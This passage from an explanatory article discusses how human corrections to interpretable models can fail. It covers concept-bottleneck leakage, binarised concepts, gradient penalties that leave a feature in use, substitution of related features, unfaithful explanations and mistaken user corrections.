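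Accurate concepts don't prevent this, because both of these spurs were really there. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the answer. The test trains one classifier on their true values and another on the network's predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values contain extra information about the answer.

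Information can also bypass the concepts. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a direct route from the image to the answer to make up for missing concepts. A doctor could then remove the spur from the concepts, but it could still affect the answer through the direct route. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one of four designs, but that design predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that the concepts explain the answer.

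One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the second stage. Both spurs would then have the value 1, so the doctor's confirmation would change nothing. But the second stage could no longer distinguish mild cases from severe ones. In the simulated corrections of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with yes/no concepts started with much lower accuracy than the paper's own models, and improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected. The paper instead penalises extra information during training, and its models' accuracy rose steadily with each group of corrected concepts.

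### Repairing the explanation but not the model

An edit can remove a bad reason from the explanation while the model continues to use it. For example, a gradient penalty only discourages sensitivity to small changes. A network's output could jump suddenly between two shades of the grey square and stay constant on either side of the jump. The gradient would then be zero for almost every image, even though the shade still determined the answer. Ross and colleagues could rule this out for their digits because they tested the network on squares with random shades.

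The model may also replace a rejected feature with a related one. If a loan officer marks the credit record as irrelevant, the model may learn to use the number of unpaid bills, which contains much of the same information. Another problem is that CAIPI gets its explanations from a separate program. According to *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023), Teso later warned that such explanations can be fragile and unfaithful, in which case people may correct reasons the model never used.

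With language models, the explanation may be the only thing that changes. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) gives a model its answer, its explanation and feedback, and prompts it for a better explanation but not a new answer. This can make the explanation more accurate, but it doesn't correct the answer.

### Wrong corrections

The tests with perfect corrections show little about what happens when people make mistakes. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who knows little about a subject can teach a model bad reasoning, and then find its predictions convincing because they match the person's own. Deferring to the program is no safer. After CoExplain repeatedly removed a house's age, one participant gave up on using it and decided to follow the AI.

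Some methods limit the damage from faulty corrections. Ross and colleagues penalise the use of marked features instead of deleting them, because the markings may be imprecise. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to examples that come from unreliable corrections. CoExplain shows the accuracy of each version of the rules, so users can see how much an edit lowers it.

However, a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a correction was wrong. The digit network scored 99.6% on its training images with the grey squares, while the same network trained without squares scored 98%. A correction that stopped the network from using the squares could therefore look like a mistake if it were measured on those images. Someone has to test the model on images where the squares no longer reveal the digit to find out that the correction was right.
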